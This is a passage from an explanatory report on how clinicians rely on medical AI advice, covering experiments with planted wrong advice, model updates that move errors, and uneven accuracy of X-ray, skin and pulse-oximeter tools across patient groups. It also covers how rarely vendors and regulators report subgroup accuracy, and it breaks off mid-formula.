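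Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected unhumanlike errors, such as failures on easy tasks, to put people off. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, with one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Failures on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept a tool with unhumanlike abilities, such as a calculator, as long as they can predict it. Their experiment couldn't test that idea, because the two patterns of failure were about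 equally easy to spot.

The bids also suggest poor resolution of trust. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate should have bid about 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five, a difference of 20 cents. The actual bids differed by six. But participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so some may have bid low because they doubted their own instructions. Direct comparisons of error patterns are still scarce, as *Navigating AI Errors* noted in July 2026.

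### When an update moves the errors

Someone who has learned where a system fails can lose that advantage when the developer improves the system. In a companion paper, also from 2019, Bansal's team found that updating to a more accurate model can lower the joint performance of the person and the AI if the new model fails on cases the old one got right.

The two-group tool shows how this can happen. The clinician follows it for group A, uses her own judgement for group B, and is right for 935 of 1,000 patients. An update then raises the tool's accuracy for group B from 65% to 90% and lowers it for group A from 95% to 94%, so its overall accuracy rises from 92% to 93.6%. But if nobody tells her what has changed, she carries on as before and is right for 926 patients (846 in group A and 80 in group B), nine fewer than before the update.

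Bansal's team proposed that developers measure an update's compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. They recommended training updates to avoid new errors where users have learned to trust the system. But an update with high compatibility can still make a user's decisions worse. If the update in the example makes new errors only on those nine patients, its compatibility is 99%, but the clinician does worse because all nine are in the group for which she follows the tool.

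Backward-compatible training has since become standard for systems that search image collections, according to *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026). It was first used there to spare engineers from reprocessing the whole collection after each update, so its spread doesn't mean that developers now protect what users have learned. Users may not notice what an update has changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a study in which people often kept their trust in a system after an update had made it worse.

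Hatherley calls the wider problem *update opacity*, meaning that even an expert can't tell why the new version answers the same case differently from the old one. A doctor may see two patients with identical symptoms a month apart and get two different diagnoses from the program, with no way to tell whether the change is an improvement. If hospitals update their copies separately, a doctor who works at two of them may see the same conflict within a week. Performance recovers as users relearn the system, but mistakes in the meantime harm patients. Human experts change their minds too, but Hatherley argues that a colleague can answer questions about the reasons.

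Hatherley considers one remedy, an update card that briefly lists what has changed in a system's accuracy, limitations and biases, but doubts that it would do enough. The card wouldn't explain changes in the system's reasoning, and nobody could keep up with the cards for a system that changed every other day. The clinician in the example doesn't need that explanation, though. If a card gave the tool's accuracy for each group before and after the update, she would know to start following it for group B, and she would then be right about 936 patients, one more than before the update.

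## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice from AI?

How often clinicians follow wrong advice from AI varies widely between experiments. In one, doctors and medical students gave up 54% of their right answers after seeing wrong advice. In another, dermatologists gave up 14%. Researchers decide beforehand which advice will be wrong, then count how often clinicians follow it. Hospitals can't easily do the same with a system in daily use, where feedback is slow and patchy.

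### Mammograms with a flawless start

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system, whose errors the researchers could choose. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026) includes the experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses.

Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The right and wrong suggestions were for different mammograms, so these figures don't show how many of the 12 with wrong suggestions the radiologists would have rated correctly without help. Part of each gap may also come from right suggestions helping rather than wrong ones doing harm.

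The flawless opening gave the radiologists good reason to trust the system. Suppose a radiologist thinks the system is right either 95% or 70% of the time, and can tell from her own reading that its first ten suggestions are right. A 95% system would get ten in a row right about 60% of the time, and a 70% system about 3% of the time. Seeing ten right suggestions should therefore multiply her odds that the system is the better one by about 21. After the flawless opening, the system was right exactly 70% of the time. Lee and See's account of inertia suggests that trust would have stayed too high for a while even among radiologists who noticed the errors.

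A real program could create the same false impression if a hospital first tried it on routine cases. But the experiment measures how radiologists respond to a system that suddenly gets worse, not to one that errs at a steady rate.

### Eardrums and chest X-rays

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 259 people in Sweden 21 photographs of eardrums, each for 30 seconds. Most participants were primary care doctors, many still in specialist training, and 78 were students. They first classified each eardrum, without advice, as normal, acutely infected, or healthy apart from fluid behind it. Then they saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI but that one of the researchers had made up. These probabilities favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and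 a wrong one for three.

The advice raised overall accuracy from 64% to 75%, but on the three photographs with wrong advice, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%. Participants had classified those three correctly 322 times, and they abandoned 174 of these correct answers, which is the 54% mentioned above.

That percentage overstates the influence of the advice, because participants also changed their answers for no apparent reason. When their first answer and the advice were both right, they still switched to a wrong answer 9% of the time. The three photographs were also harder than the others, so participants were probably less sure of their first answers. The fall of 16 percentage points in accuracy is a safer measure of the harm.

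Wrong advice can mislead doctors just as much when they think it comes from a person as when they think it comes from an AI. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to how often either group reached the right diagnosis.

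Gaube and colleagues call physicians susceptible if they misdiagnosed both of the cases that came with wrong advice. 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians were susceptible. Chance could explain most of this, so the figures don't show that susceptibility is a lasting trait of certain doctors. The radiologists were right in about half of their cases with wrong advice. If each radiologist had had a 50% chance of being right on each case, 25% would have got both wrong and 25% both right. The actual figures were both 28%. Some physicians would also have missed these diagnoses without any advice, but the experiment can't show how many, because everyone received advice on every case.

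### Written advice

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may make errors harder to spot. In a randomised trial, Qazi and colleagues gave physicians flawed diagnostic advice from a language model. Sánchez reports that the advice misled the physicians even though they had training in AI literacy. Without a comparison with untrained physicians, we can't tell whether the training reduced the problem.

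*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) calls the trial a clear case of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence or without looking for any. Van Zyl distinguishes errors of commission, such as treating a disease that the system wrongly reports, from errors of omission, such as overlooking a disease because the system didn't mention it. Most experiments that plant errors in the AI's advice test for errors of commission. Sánchez also reports evidence of errors of omission, as readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI missed a cancer.

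Clinicians may follow written advice even when they seem to notice that something is wrong. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, nurses and physicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations. Each participant worked through one of two sets of cases, both of which began with four right recommendations followed by two wrong ones. In the first set, average trust fell from 5.4 out of seven on the fourth case to 3.6 on the fifth. Participants gave these ratings before learning whether the advice was right, so many apparently had doubts. Still, 16 of the 34 accepted the fifth recommendation. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that people may accept advice because it looks plausible, saves effort or is hard to check. Participants also lost only ten points in a game for a mistake, and nobody's health was at stake.

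Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested a program that underlines sentences in a child's medical records matching the diagnostic criteria for autism, then suggests a diagnosis. Each of 21 clinicians, about half of them still in training, read four children's records, two with the program and two without, and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. When the program was wrong, the trainees got none of their four decisions right, and the fully trained clinicians got four of six right. When the program was right, the trainees got 11 of 16 right and the trained clinicians nine of 16.

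The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but it depends on only ten decisions made with wrong advice. In one of the two cases that the program misjudged, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. Four of the six clinicians who saw the program's wrong suggestion for that child got the case wrong, but so did three of the six who worked without the program.

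### When clinicians ignore the advice

The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study behaved very differently from Hedman's participants, although both groups were right 64% of the time without help and received advice that was better than their own judgement.

| | Eardrums (Hedman and colleagues) | Skin lesions (Küper and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI | 86% | 79% |
| Right answers given up after wrong advice | 54% | 14% |
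| Wrong answers corrected after right advice | 51% | 10% |
| Right answers changed to wrong ones despite right advice | 9% | 0.2% |

The last row suggests that experimental design explains part of the contrast. Küper's dermatologists saw the advice immediately after giving their own answer, which was still on the screen, and they had to move a slider to change it. Hedman's participants classified all 21 eardrums before they saw any advice, so they may not have remembered their answers. Asking clinicians to commit to an answer first may keep them from changing wrong answers as well as right ones.

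The participants and the AI's errors also differed. The dermatologists were specialists with an average of 15 years' experience, and they knew the AI was right about 80% of the time. Küper and colleagues chose the wrong advice without regard to how difficult the images were, and they mixed right and wrong advice in random order, so the dermatologists did not start with a run of only correct advice. The scoring may miss small changes of mind, because a dermatologist could move the slider towards the AI's answer without crossing the line between right and wrong. But on average the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's answer.

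Physicians can also gain little from a language model that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only the usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez. The physicians may have relied on GPT-4 too little, but they had to prompt it themselves, and some may never have got its best answer.

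A more recent randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs of copying in real consultations. The researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. It did little better than chance, and the notes didn't differ significantly in their diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about wrong advice, because a doctor who accepted only a few bad suggestions would hardly affect such a comparison.

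*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, found reports that clinicians also dismiss automated alerts, and that trust collapsed after errors even when the system was performing as well as expected. Frequent false alarms added to clinicians' work. But dismissing an alert isn't always underreliance. Sánchez cites an outside test of a sepsis model already in use at hospitals, which had an area under the curve of 0.63. This means the model would score a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it only 63% of the time. A nurse who has learned to ignore most alerts from such a model may have calibrated her trust quite well.

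### Are a person and an AI better together?

Most of these experiments show both overreliance and underreliance, so it isn't clear whether clinicians do better with or without the AI. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and online workers. Every experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together.

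On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 lower than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same earlier study. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

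People made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations. When a person decides, the combined accuracy equals the AI's accuracy, plus the share of cases in which the person avoids the AI's mistake, minus the share in which the person replaces its right answer with a wrong one. So if the combination does worse than the AI alone, people must have replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than they avoided the AI's mistakes. The losses in the hotel task therefore came from rejecting good advice, however often people also followed bad advice. The same is true of Hedman's participants, who ended up wrong despite right advice 1,030 times and right despite wrong advice 192 times. They would have scored higher by copying the AI every time.

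Overreliance still matters, since some mistakes do more harm than others, but teaching clinicians to be generally more sceptical could lower their accuracy.

A large trial of a real system is more reassuring than the studies with planted errors. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists screened 105,934 women for breast cancer, some with AI support and some by the standard method of two readers. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.0 by the standard method. If they had accepted the AI's false alarms uncritically, specificity would probably have fallen, but it was 98.5% in both groups. If the AI had often led radiologists to dismiss a correct suspicion, we would expect more cancers to come to light between screening rounds, but this didn't happen. The trial can't show how often individual radiologists followed wrong advice, only that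 any such errors didn't outweigh the benefits on these measures.

The meta-analysis may also underestimate what people can achieve with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined its 74 papers. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. With feedback, people and AI together did 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, and without feedback they did 0.17 worse. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, and none of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. Still, the pattern fits the chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which feedback helped.

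### What makes clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice

Experience seems to protect clinicians from wrong advice, but comparing their accuracy after they receive it can exaggerate the effect. Experienced doctors are often more accurate to begin with, so they would get more of these cases right even if the advice influenced them just as much. Hedman and colleagues write that incorrect suggestions didn't mislead the most experienced doctors in their study, but those doctors' accuracy fell from 56% to 36% on the three photographs with wrong advice. The drop was at least as large as in any other group, but they remained the most accurate because they started higher.

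Better evidence comes from a small 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI's markings, some of which wrongly indicated an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Without the markings, inexperienced readers rated the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, moderately experienced readers in 18, and the most experienced in 19. With the markings, the count fell to seven for inexperienced readers and 14 for moderately experienced readers, but stayed at 19 for the most experienced. Since the three groups did about equally well without the AI, the difference probably reflects resistance to advice rather than skill at reading scans. With only nine readers, though, one or two unusual people could have produced it.

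In Küper's study, more experienced dermatologists were slightly better at resisting wrong advice but slightly less willing to accept right advice, and they gained no more from the AI than their junior colleagues did. Clinicians may also lose some of the skill they need to resist wrong advice once they use AI routinely. In a before-and-after study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics adopted AI, and in 22.4% after they had used it routinely.

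Clinicians have more trouble catching a system's errors on difficult cases, especially when the errors are plausible. In the aneurysm study, some of the false markings were on harmless variations in the arteries that can look like aneurysms. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice was especially damaging on X-rays where the disease lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss it. Choudhury's participants were worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones on cases they found difficult. These findings suggest that clinicians are least able to correct a system on the cases where they most need its help. None of these experiments tied the errors to a patient's group, so they can't show whether clinicians would notice if a system failed mainly on, say, darker skin.

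The evidence on time pressure is weaker. Strong and colleagues found that some studies linked time pressure to overreliance. Choudhury's participants accepted about half of the wrong recommendations whether they had 45 seconds per case or no limit. The two conditions used different cases, which could have hidden an effect. Forty-five seconds may also be enough to read a short vignette, and the result is weak evidence of how clinicians behave on a night shift with a full waiting room.

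The usual explanation for Dratsch's results is that participants came to trust the AI because its early recommendations were right, but none of these experiments compares starting with only right recommendations to starting with a mix of right and wrong ones. Choudhury's results give this explanation little support. After four right recommendations in a row, 28 of 68 participants (41%) accepted the first wrong one, which is below the average acceptance rate for wrong recommendations. Four cases may be too few to build much trust, and participants could see from their scores that the game penalised mistakes.

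In all these studies the advice was wrong unusually often, from one case in seven in Hedman's to more than half of cases in Choudhury's. Clinicians who use a more accurate system will encounter fewer errors, but they may also catch a smaller share of them, as people doing several tasks at once did with highly reliable automation.

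## How accurate is medical AI for different groups of patients, and what are users told?

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose which patients the AI would get wrong. Audits of real systems, where nobody makes that choice, often find that the AI is wrong more often for some groups of patients than for others. Much of the evidence comes from programs that read chest X-rays or photographs of skin, because large collections of these images are public.

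### Missed disease on chest X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on three American collections of X-rays, separately and combined. The collections held 707,626 images from 129,819 patients in total. The researchers measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients whom a classifier labelled "no finding", meaning no sign of disease.

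The classifier trained on images from Boston missed disease more often in women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. It often did even worse for people in two of these groups. For example, it missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women.

The same groups had fewer false alarms, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the classifier was biased towards labelling these patients healthy. If it were only worse at reading their X-rays, it would have produced more false alarms as well as more missed diagnoses.

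A doctor who already has a "no finding" result may care more about the chance that the patient is ill anyway. On this measure, the classifier did better for women than for men and for younger patients than for older ones, because illness was less common among women and younger patients.

The pattern did not hold in a collection from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health, where the classifier missed disease more often in men than in women, and most often in people over 80. That collection has few patients over 80, and the hospital admits only people with diseases that its doctors are studying. Even so, a hospital can't assume that a program will miss disease most often in the same groups as it did elsewhere.

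Later models also miss disease more often in some groups of patients than in others. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model that learns by matching X-rays to radiologists' written reports. They used five collections of X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The model detected several conditions at least as well as radiologists did, but it missed disease more often in women, in patients aged 18 to 40 and in Black patients. In the Boston collection, its rate of missed disease differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80.

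Yang and colleagues also found larger gaps between patient groups for the model than for three radiologists who read the same images. The comparison by race uses 666 images from Stanford. If Black patients were as rare in that sample as in the full Stanford collection, only about 36 of the images showed Black patients, and even fewer showed Black patients with any one disease. The model's gap between Black and white patients is better established, because the Boston collection has more than 55,000 images of Black patients.

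### Why accuracy differs between groups

A program learns what disease looks like from examples, so it tends to learn less about groups with few examples. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* (2024) reports that programs trained mostly on images of fair skin do significantly worse on darker skin. The same review describes a program trained mainly on images of East Asian skin that did poorly on white Americans. This is good evidence that the mix of training images matters, because the program did poorly on a group that the mix usually favors.

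In 2022 Daneshjou and colleagues tested dermatology programs on Diverse Dermatology Images, a small set of photographs whose diagnoses pathologists had confirmed. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) reports that the programs were less accurate on darker skin and on uncommon diseases, and that further training on well-chosen images reduced the gap. A meta-analysis, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025), found that the area under the curve (the chance that a program scores a diseased lesion above a harmless one) was on average 0.07 lower on darker skin.

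A shortage of examples doesn't explain every gap in accuracy. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* (2025) reports an area under the curve of 0.901 for white patients and 0.870 for Black patients, and attributes the difference to uneven data. But the database also held more men than women, and the model did about equally well for both (0.892 for men and 0.900 for women).

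Extra images may not close an accuracy gap between groups if the disease itself looks different in each group. Redness from inflammation, for example, is harder to see on dark skin. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* (Ong, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which diabetic eye disease looked different in different ethnic groups, although the patients were of similar age and had similar blood sugar control. With skin images, researchers have trouble telling whether a gap comes from such differences or from a shortage of examples, because the usual collections have both problems. The most common skin scale, the Fitzpatrick skin types, adds to the difficulty. It describes how skin reacts to sunlight, and *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026) notes that researchers have questioned how valid and repeatable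 it is as a measure of skin tone.

A program can also accurately predict the wrong thing. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It ranked people by their expected healthcare costs, as a stand-in for how much care they needed. But Black patients tended to be sicker than white patients with the same costs, because they had less access to care. Correcting the fault would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to Ong and colleagues. If a program predicts costs equally well for both groups, an ordinary audit of its accuracy for each group could miss this fault, because the audit checks the predictions against costs rather than need for care.

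Chest X-ray data may have a milder version of this problem. The labels in Seyyed-Kalantari's collections came from software that read radiologists' reports. If radiologists overlook disease more often in some groups, the labels will contain the same mistakes, and a program that repeats those mistakes will look accurate. The true gaps could therefore be larger than the measured ones.

Another possible cause is that a program uses signs of a patient's group as a shortcut to a diagnosis. For example, if most young patients in the training data are healthy, a program can raise its average accuracy by leaning towards "healthy" whenever an X-ray appears to show a young person, but it will miss more of the young people who are ill. This would produce the pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found, with more missed disease and fewer false alarms in the same groups.

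Yang and colleagues tested whether CheXzero picks up patients' sex, age and race from X-rays, which it would need to do to use them as shortcuts in diagnosis. They left the model unchanged and trained a simple classifier to predict these characteristics from its internal representation of 480 X-rays. The area under the curve was 0.92 for identifying women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40, and 0.78 for Black patients. Three experienced radiologists did only slightly better than chance at identifying race. The test shows that the model picks up these characteristics, but not that it uses them in its diagnoses. To show that, researchers would have to remove the information and see whether the gaps between groups shrank.

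Many programs give each patient a score and flag those whose score passes a threshold. If ill patients in one group tend to score slightly lower than ill patients in other groups, the same threshold will miss more of them. The best measurements of this effect come from a device that works without AI.

### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it to estimate the blood's oxygen saturation. Skin pigment interferes with the red light. In experiments on pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (2025) found that pigment made both the red-light signal and the device's output respond less to changes in oxygen.

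In 1990 Jubran and Tobin found that a pulse oximeter reading of 92% reliably indicated enough oxygen in white patients, but that the reading had to be 95% in Black patients, according to *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* (2023). A 2005 laboratory study found that some oximeters read too high in healthy volunteers with dark skin. The error received little attention in everyday practice until 2020, when Sjoding and colleagues compared readings with blood tests from intensive care. They found that oximeters had missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients, as *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* (2022) recounts.

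During the COVID-19 pandemic, England's National Health Service gave patients oximeters to use at home. It told them to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower, and to go to an emergency department at 92% or lower. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five models from this scheme on 903 intensive care patients. They measured skin tone with a light meter instead of relying on ethnicity, and compared 11,018 readings with blood samples.

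At the same true oxygen level, the oximeters read only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin, but this small difference matters because many patients' levels were close to the thresholds. When true saturation was 92% or lower, the share of readings above 94%, which a patient at home would have found reassuring, ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% on light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin, depending on the oximeter model. False alarms were less common on dark skin.

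A small shift can do this while hardly changing the average error. In an invented example, an oximeter reads one point too high on average when true saturation is 92%, and one point too low when it is 98%. Readings vary around these averages with a standard deviation of two points. Dark skin adds one point to every reading.

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading at a true 92% | 93% | 94% |
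| Share of those readings above 94% | 31% | 50% |
| Average reading at a true 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Typical error over all readings, in points | 2.24 | 2.16 |

The last row gives the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) if one reading in six comes from a patient at 92% and the rest from patients at 98%. This error is slightly smaller on dark skin because the extra point corrects the many readings that were too low. But on dark skin the device misses half the patients at 92% instead of a third.

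The international standard for oximeters measures accuracy only by root mean square error, which Martin and colleagues found had no consistent relation to skin tone. The standard requires tests on only ten people and has no requirements about their skin tone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recommended testing on people with a range of skin tones since 2013, but the trade publication Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the public summaries for oximeters cleared since 2016 mention race, ethnicity or skin colour. Draft guidance from 2025, which the FDA still listed as a draft in June 2026, would allow a difference of about 1.5 points between light and dark skin, as large as the biggest difference Martin and colleagues measured.

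Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues consider using a separate threshold for each group as a remedy in X-ray classifiers, but point out that a reliable threshold is hard to estimate for a small group, and that combining sex, age and race multiplies the number of thresholds. People also don't always describe their race in the same way. Giving every group the same rates of false positives and false negatives may even require deliberately making the classifier worse for one group.

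The evidence on whether skin tone affects oximeter readings is mixed. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier study of 400 hospital patients that found no effect, though its researchers judged skin tone by eye. The patients in Martin and colleagues' own study were critically ill, and poor circulation in their fingers may have made the error larger than it would be at home.

How much harm the error does is also less certain. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (2023) describes earlier work by the same team in which falsely high readings delayed recognition that Black and Hispanic patients qualified for COVID-19 treatment. But *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (2024), a meta-analysis, found the evidence insufficient for firm conclusions about clinical harm.

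### Where recent audits find gaps, and where they don't

The accuracy of medical AI often differs between racial groups, but not always. Nine of 11 studies of AI for heart disease found significant differences between racial or ethnic groups, according to a review cited in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025). One was a difference of 13 percentage points in sensitivity between Black and white patients.

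In other systems, accuracy differs most by age. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) tested a model that predicts which intensive care patients will die within 30 days. Its area under the curve was 0.95 for patients aged 18 to 49 and 0.85 for those aged 80 or older. It ranged from 0.88 to 0.91 across racial groups and differed little by sex. The age gap could exist even if the model has learned as much about old people as about young ones. A few very sick people may stand out clearly among younger patients, while many patients over 80 have some serious risk, which makes them harder for any model to rank.

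A few audits find no gap in accuracy between groups. *Artificial-intelligence–based developmental screening for pre-school children (ages 3–6)* (2026) reviewed AI tools for screening young children's development and reported that one of them, SenseToKnow, had stable accuracy across sex, race and ethnicity. This shows that equal accuracy is achievable for at least some tasks, but the result can't be extended to the other tools in the review, most of which had no published results by group.

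### What users can find out

A clinician who wants to know how accurate a medical AI product is for a particular group of patients is unlikely to find the answer in published studies, regulators' summaries, or the information that comes with the product.

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, searched for peer-reviewed tests of commercial radiology AI products up to November 2024 and found 545 studies of 252 products. Of the 545 studies, 392 gave some breakdown of their patients by sex, age or race, but only 83 gave the product's accuracy for at least two such groups. Six of those 83 didn't state how many patients were in each group, which leaves 77 studies (14%) with usable results. These 77 studies cover 52 products, about one in five.

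Most of these studies compared men with women or one age group with another. Only eight gave both the number of patients and the accuracy for each racial or ethnic group. Lunit Insight CXR, which reads chest X-rays, had 34 studies, 16 of which gave results for at least one patient group, while 135 other products had only one study each.

Walston and colleagues found no evidence that studies have become more likely to report results by group. The odds that a study did so rose by an estimated 4% with each later year of publication, but the confidence interval ran from a 4% fall to a 13% rise, so the data are compatible with slow progress or none. Manufacturer-funded studies were about as likely to report results by group as other studies, though this estimate was also imprecise.

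Regulators' summaries are no more complete. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public documents for all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices. Of those, 145 (29%) had some information on sex subgroups and 117 (23%) had some on age subgroups. Only 183 of the 505 had even an overall figure for sensitivity.

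Almarie and colleagues examined the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. The devices' summaries reported the sex of test participants for 43.5% of devices and their race or ethnicity for 15.5%. Reporting has improved, since an earlier review found that race or ethnicity was reported for only 3.6% of devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. But these percentages measure how often summaries describe the participants, not how often they report the device's accuracy for each group. For example, a reader might learn that 12% of the patients were Black without learning how many of their cancers the device missed.

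In Japan, the manufacturer must supply a package insert with each product. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) examined the inserts for 20 AI radiology products approved by the end of 2024. None gave accuracy by age, sex or ethnicity. Sixteen gave the number of cases used to test the software on its own, but no demographic breakdown. Manufacturers may have published more in reports that the review didn't examine.

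Three of the inserts gave separate results for different makes of scanner, though not for different groups of patients. One program found 65% of lung nodules on GE scanners and 69% on Siemens and Canon scanners.

Other specialties have similar gaps in reporting. Ong and colleagues reviewed 268 studies of AI for eye disease, published between June 2020 and June 2023. The share of studies that reported race, ethnicity or ancestry was 46% in 2020, 24% in 2021, 44% in 2022 and 35% in 2023. In dermatology, researchers often can't calculate accuracy by skin tone. The 2024 melanoma review reports that only 2.1% of the images in the skin image collections researchers checked had a skin-type label.

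When the accuracy figure for a group of patients is missing, a user can't tell whether the developer never measured it or measured it and didn't publish it. The program may work equally well for every group, but the user sees only the average.

### How much an average can hide

An average sets a limit on how badly a program can do for one group. For a large group the limit is useful, but for a small one it may rule out almost nothing. Let o be the program's overall accuracy, s the group's share of patients, g its accuracy for the group and h its accuracy for everyone else. Then

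o = s × g + (1 − s) × h.

For a given overall accuracy, g is lowest when the program makes no mistakes about anyone else, so that h = 1. Putting this into the equation and solving for g gives

minimum group accuracy = 1 − (1 − o)/s.

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero, because the program makes more errors than the group has patients.

The tool in the two-group example was 92% accurate overall and 65% accurate for group B, a tenth of the patients. A clinician who knew only the overall figure could work out that the tool makes 80 errors in 1,000 patients, but not how many of them affect the 100 patients in group B. The tool's accuracy for group B could be anywhere from 20%, if all 80 errors fell on that group, to 100%, if none did.

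The table gives the minimum for groups of different sizes.

| Group's share of patients | Overall accuracy 84% | Overall accuracy 92% | Overall accuracy 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 84% | 98% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 95% |
| 10% | 0% | 20% | 90% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Walston and colleagues apply the formula to the sensitivity of Lunit Insight CXR, which averaged 84% across the studies they collected. Women made up 47% of the patients on average, so the sensitivity for women could be as low as 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%.

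For sensitivity, however, s should be the group's share of patients who have the disease, because healthy patients don't count towards sensitivity. Walston and colleagues used women's share of all patients. If women were only 35% of those with the disease, the minimum would fall to 54%. For specificity, s should be the group's share of healthy patients.

The dermatologist's program from the first section found 80 of 100 cancers, an overall sensitivity of 80%. Twenty of the 100 cancers were in patients with darker skin. The published sensitivity would be the same if the program had found every cancer in lighter-skinned patients and none in darker-skinned ones.

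These minimums are worst cases that assume every error falls on one group. That rarely happens, and the gaps that audits have measured in AI systems are usually much smaller than the formula allows. But a clinician who knows only the average accuracy can't tell whether the gap for a small group is two percentage points or forty.

### Why group figures need so many patients

To find out, someone has to measure the program's accuracy for the group itself. Suppose a program flags 18 of 20 diseased patients from one group, a sensitivity of 90%. With so few patients, luck has a large influence on the result. Walston and colleagues use a standard formula, the Wilson interval, to calculate how large. If p is the observed share and n the number of diseased patients, the 95% interval runs between the two values of

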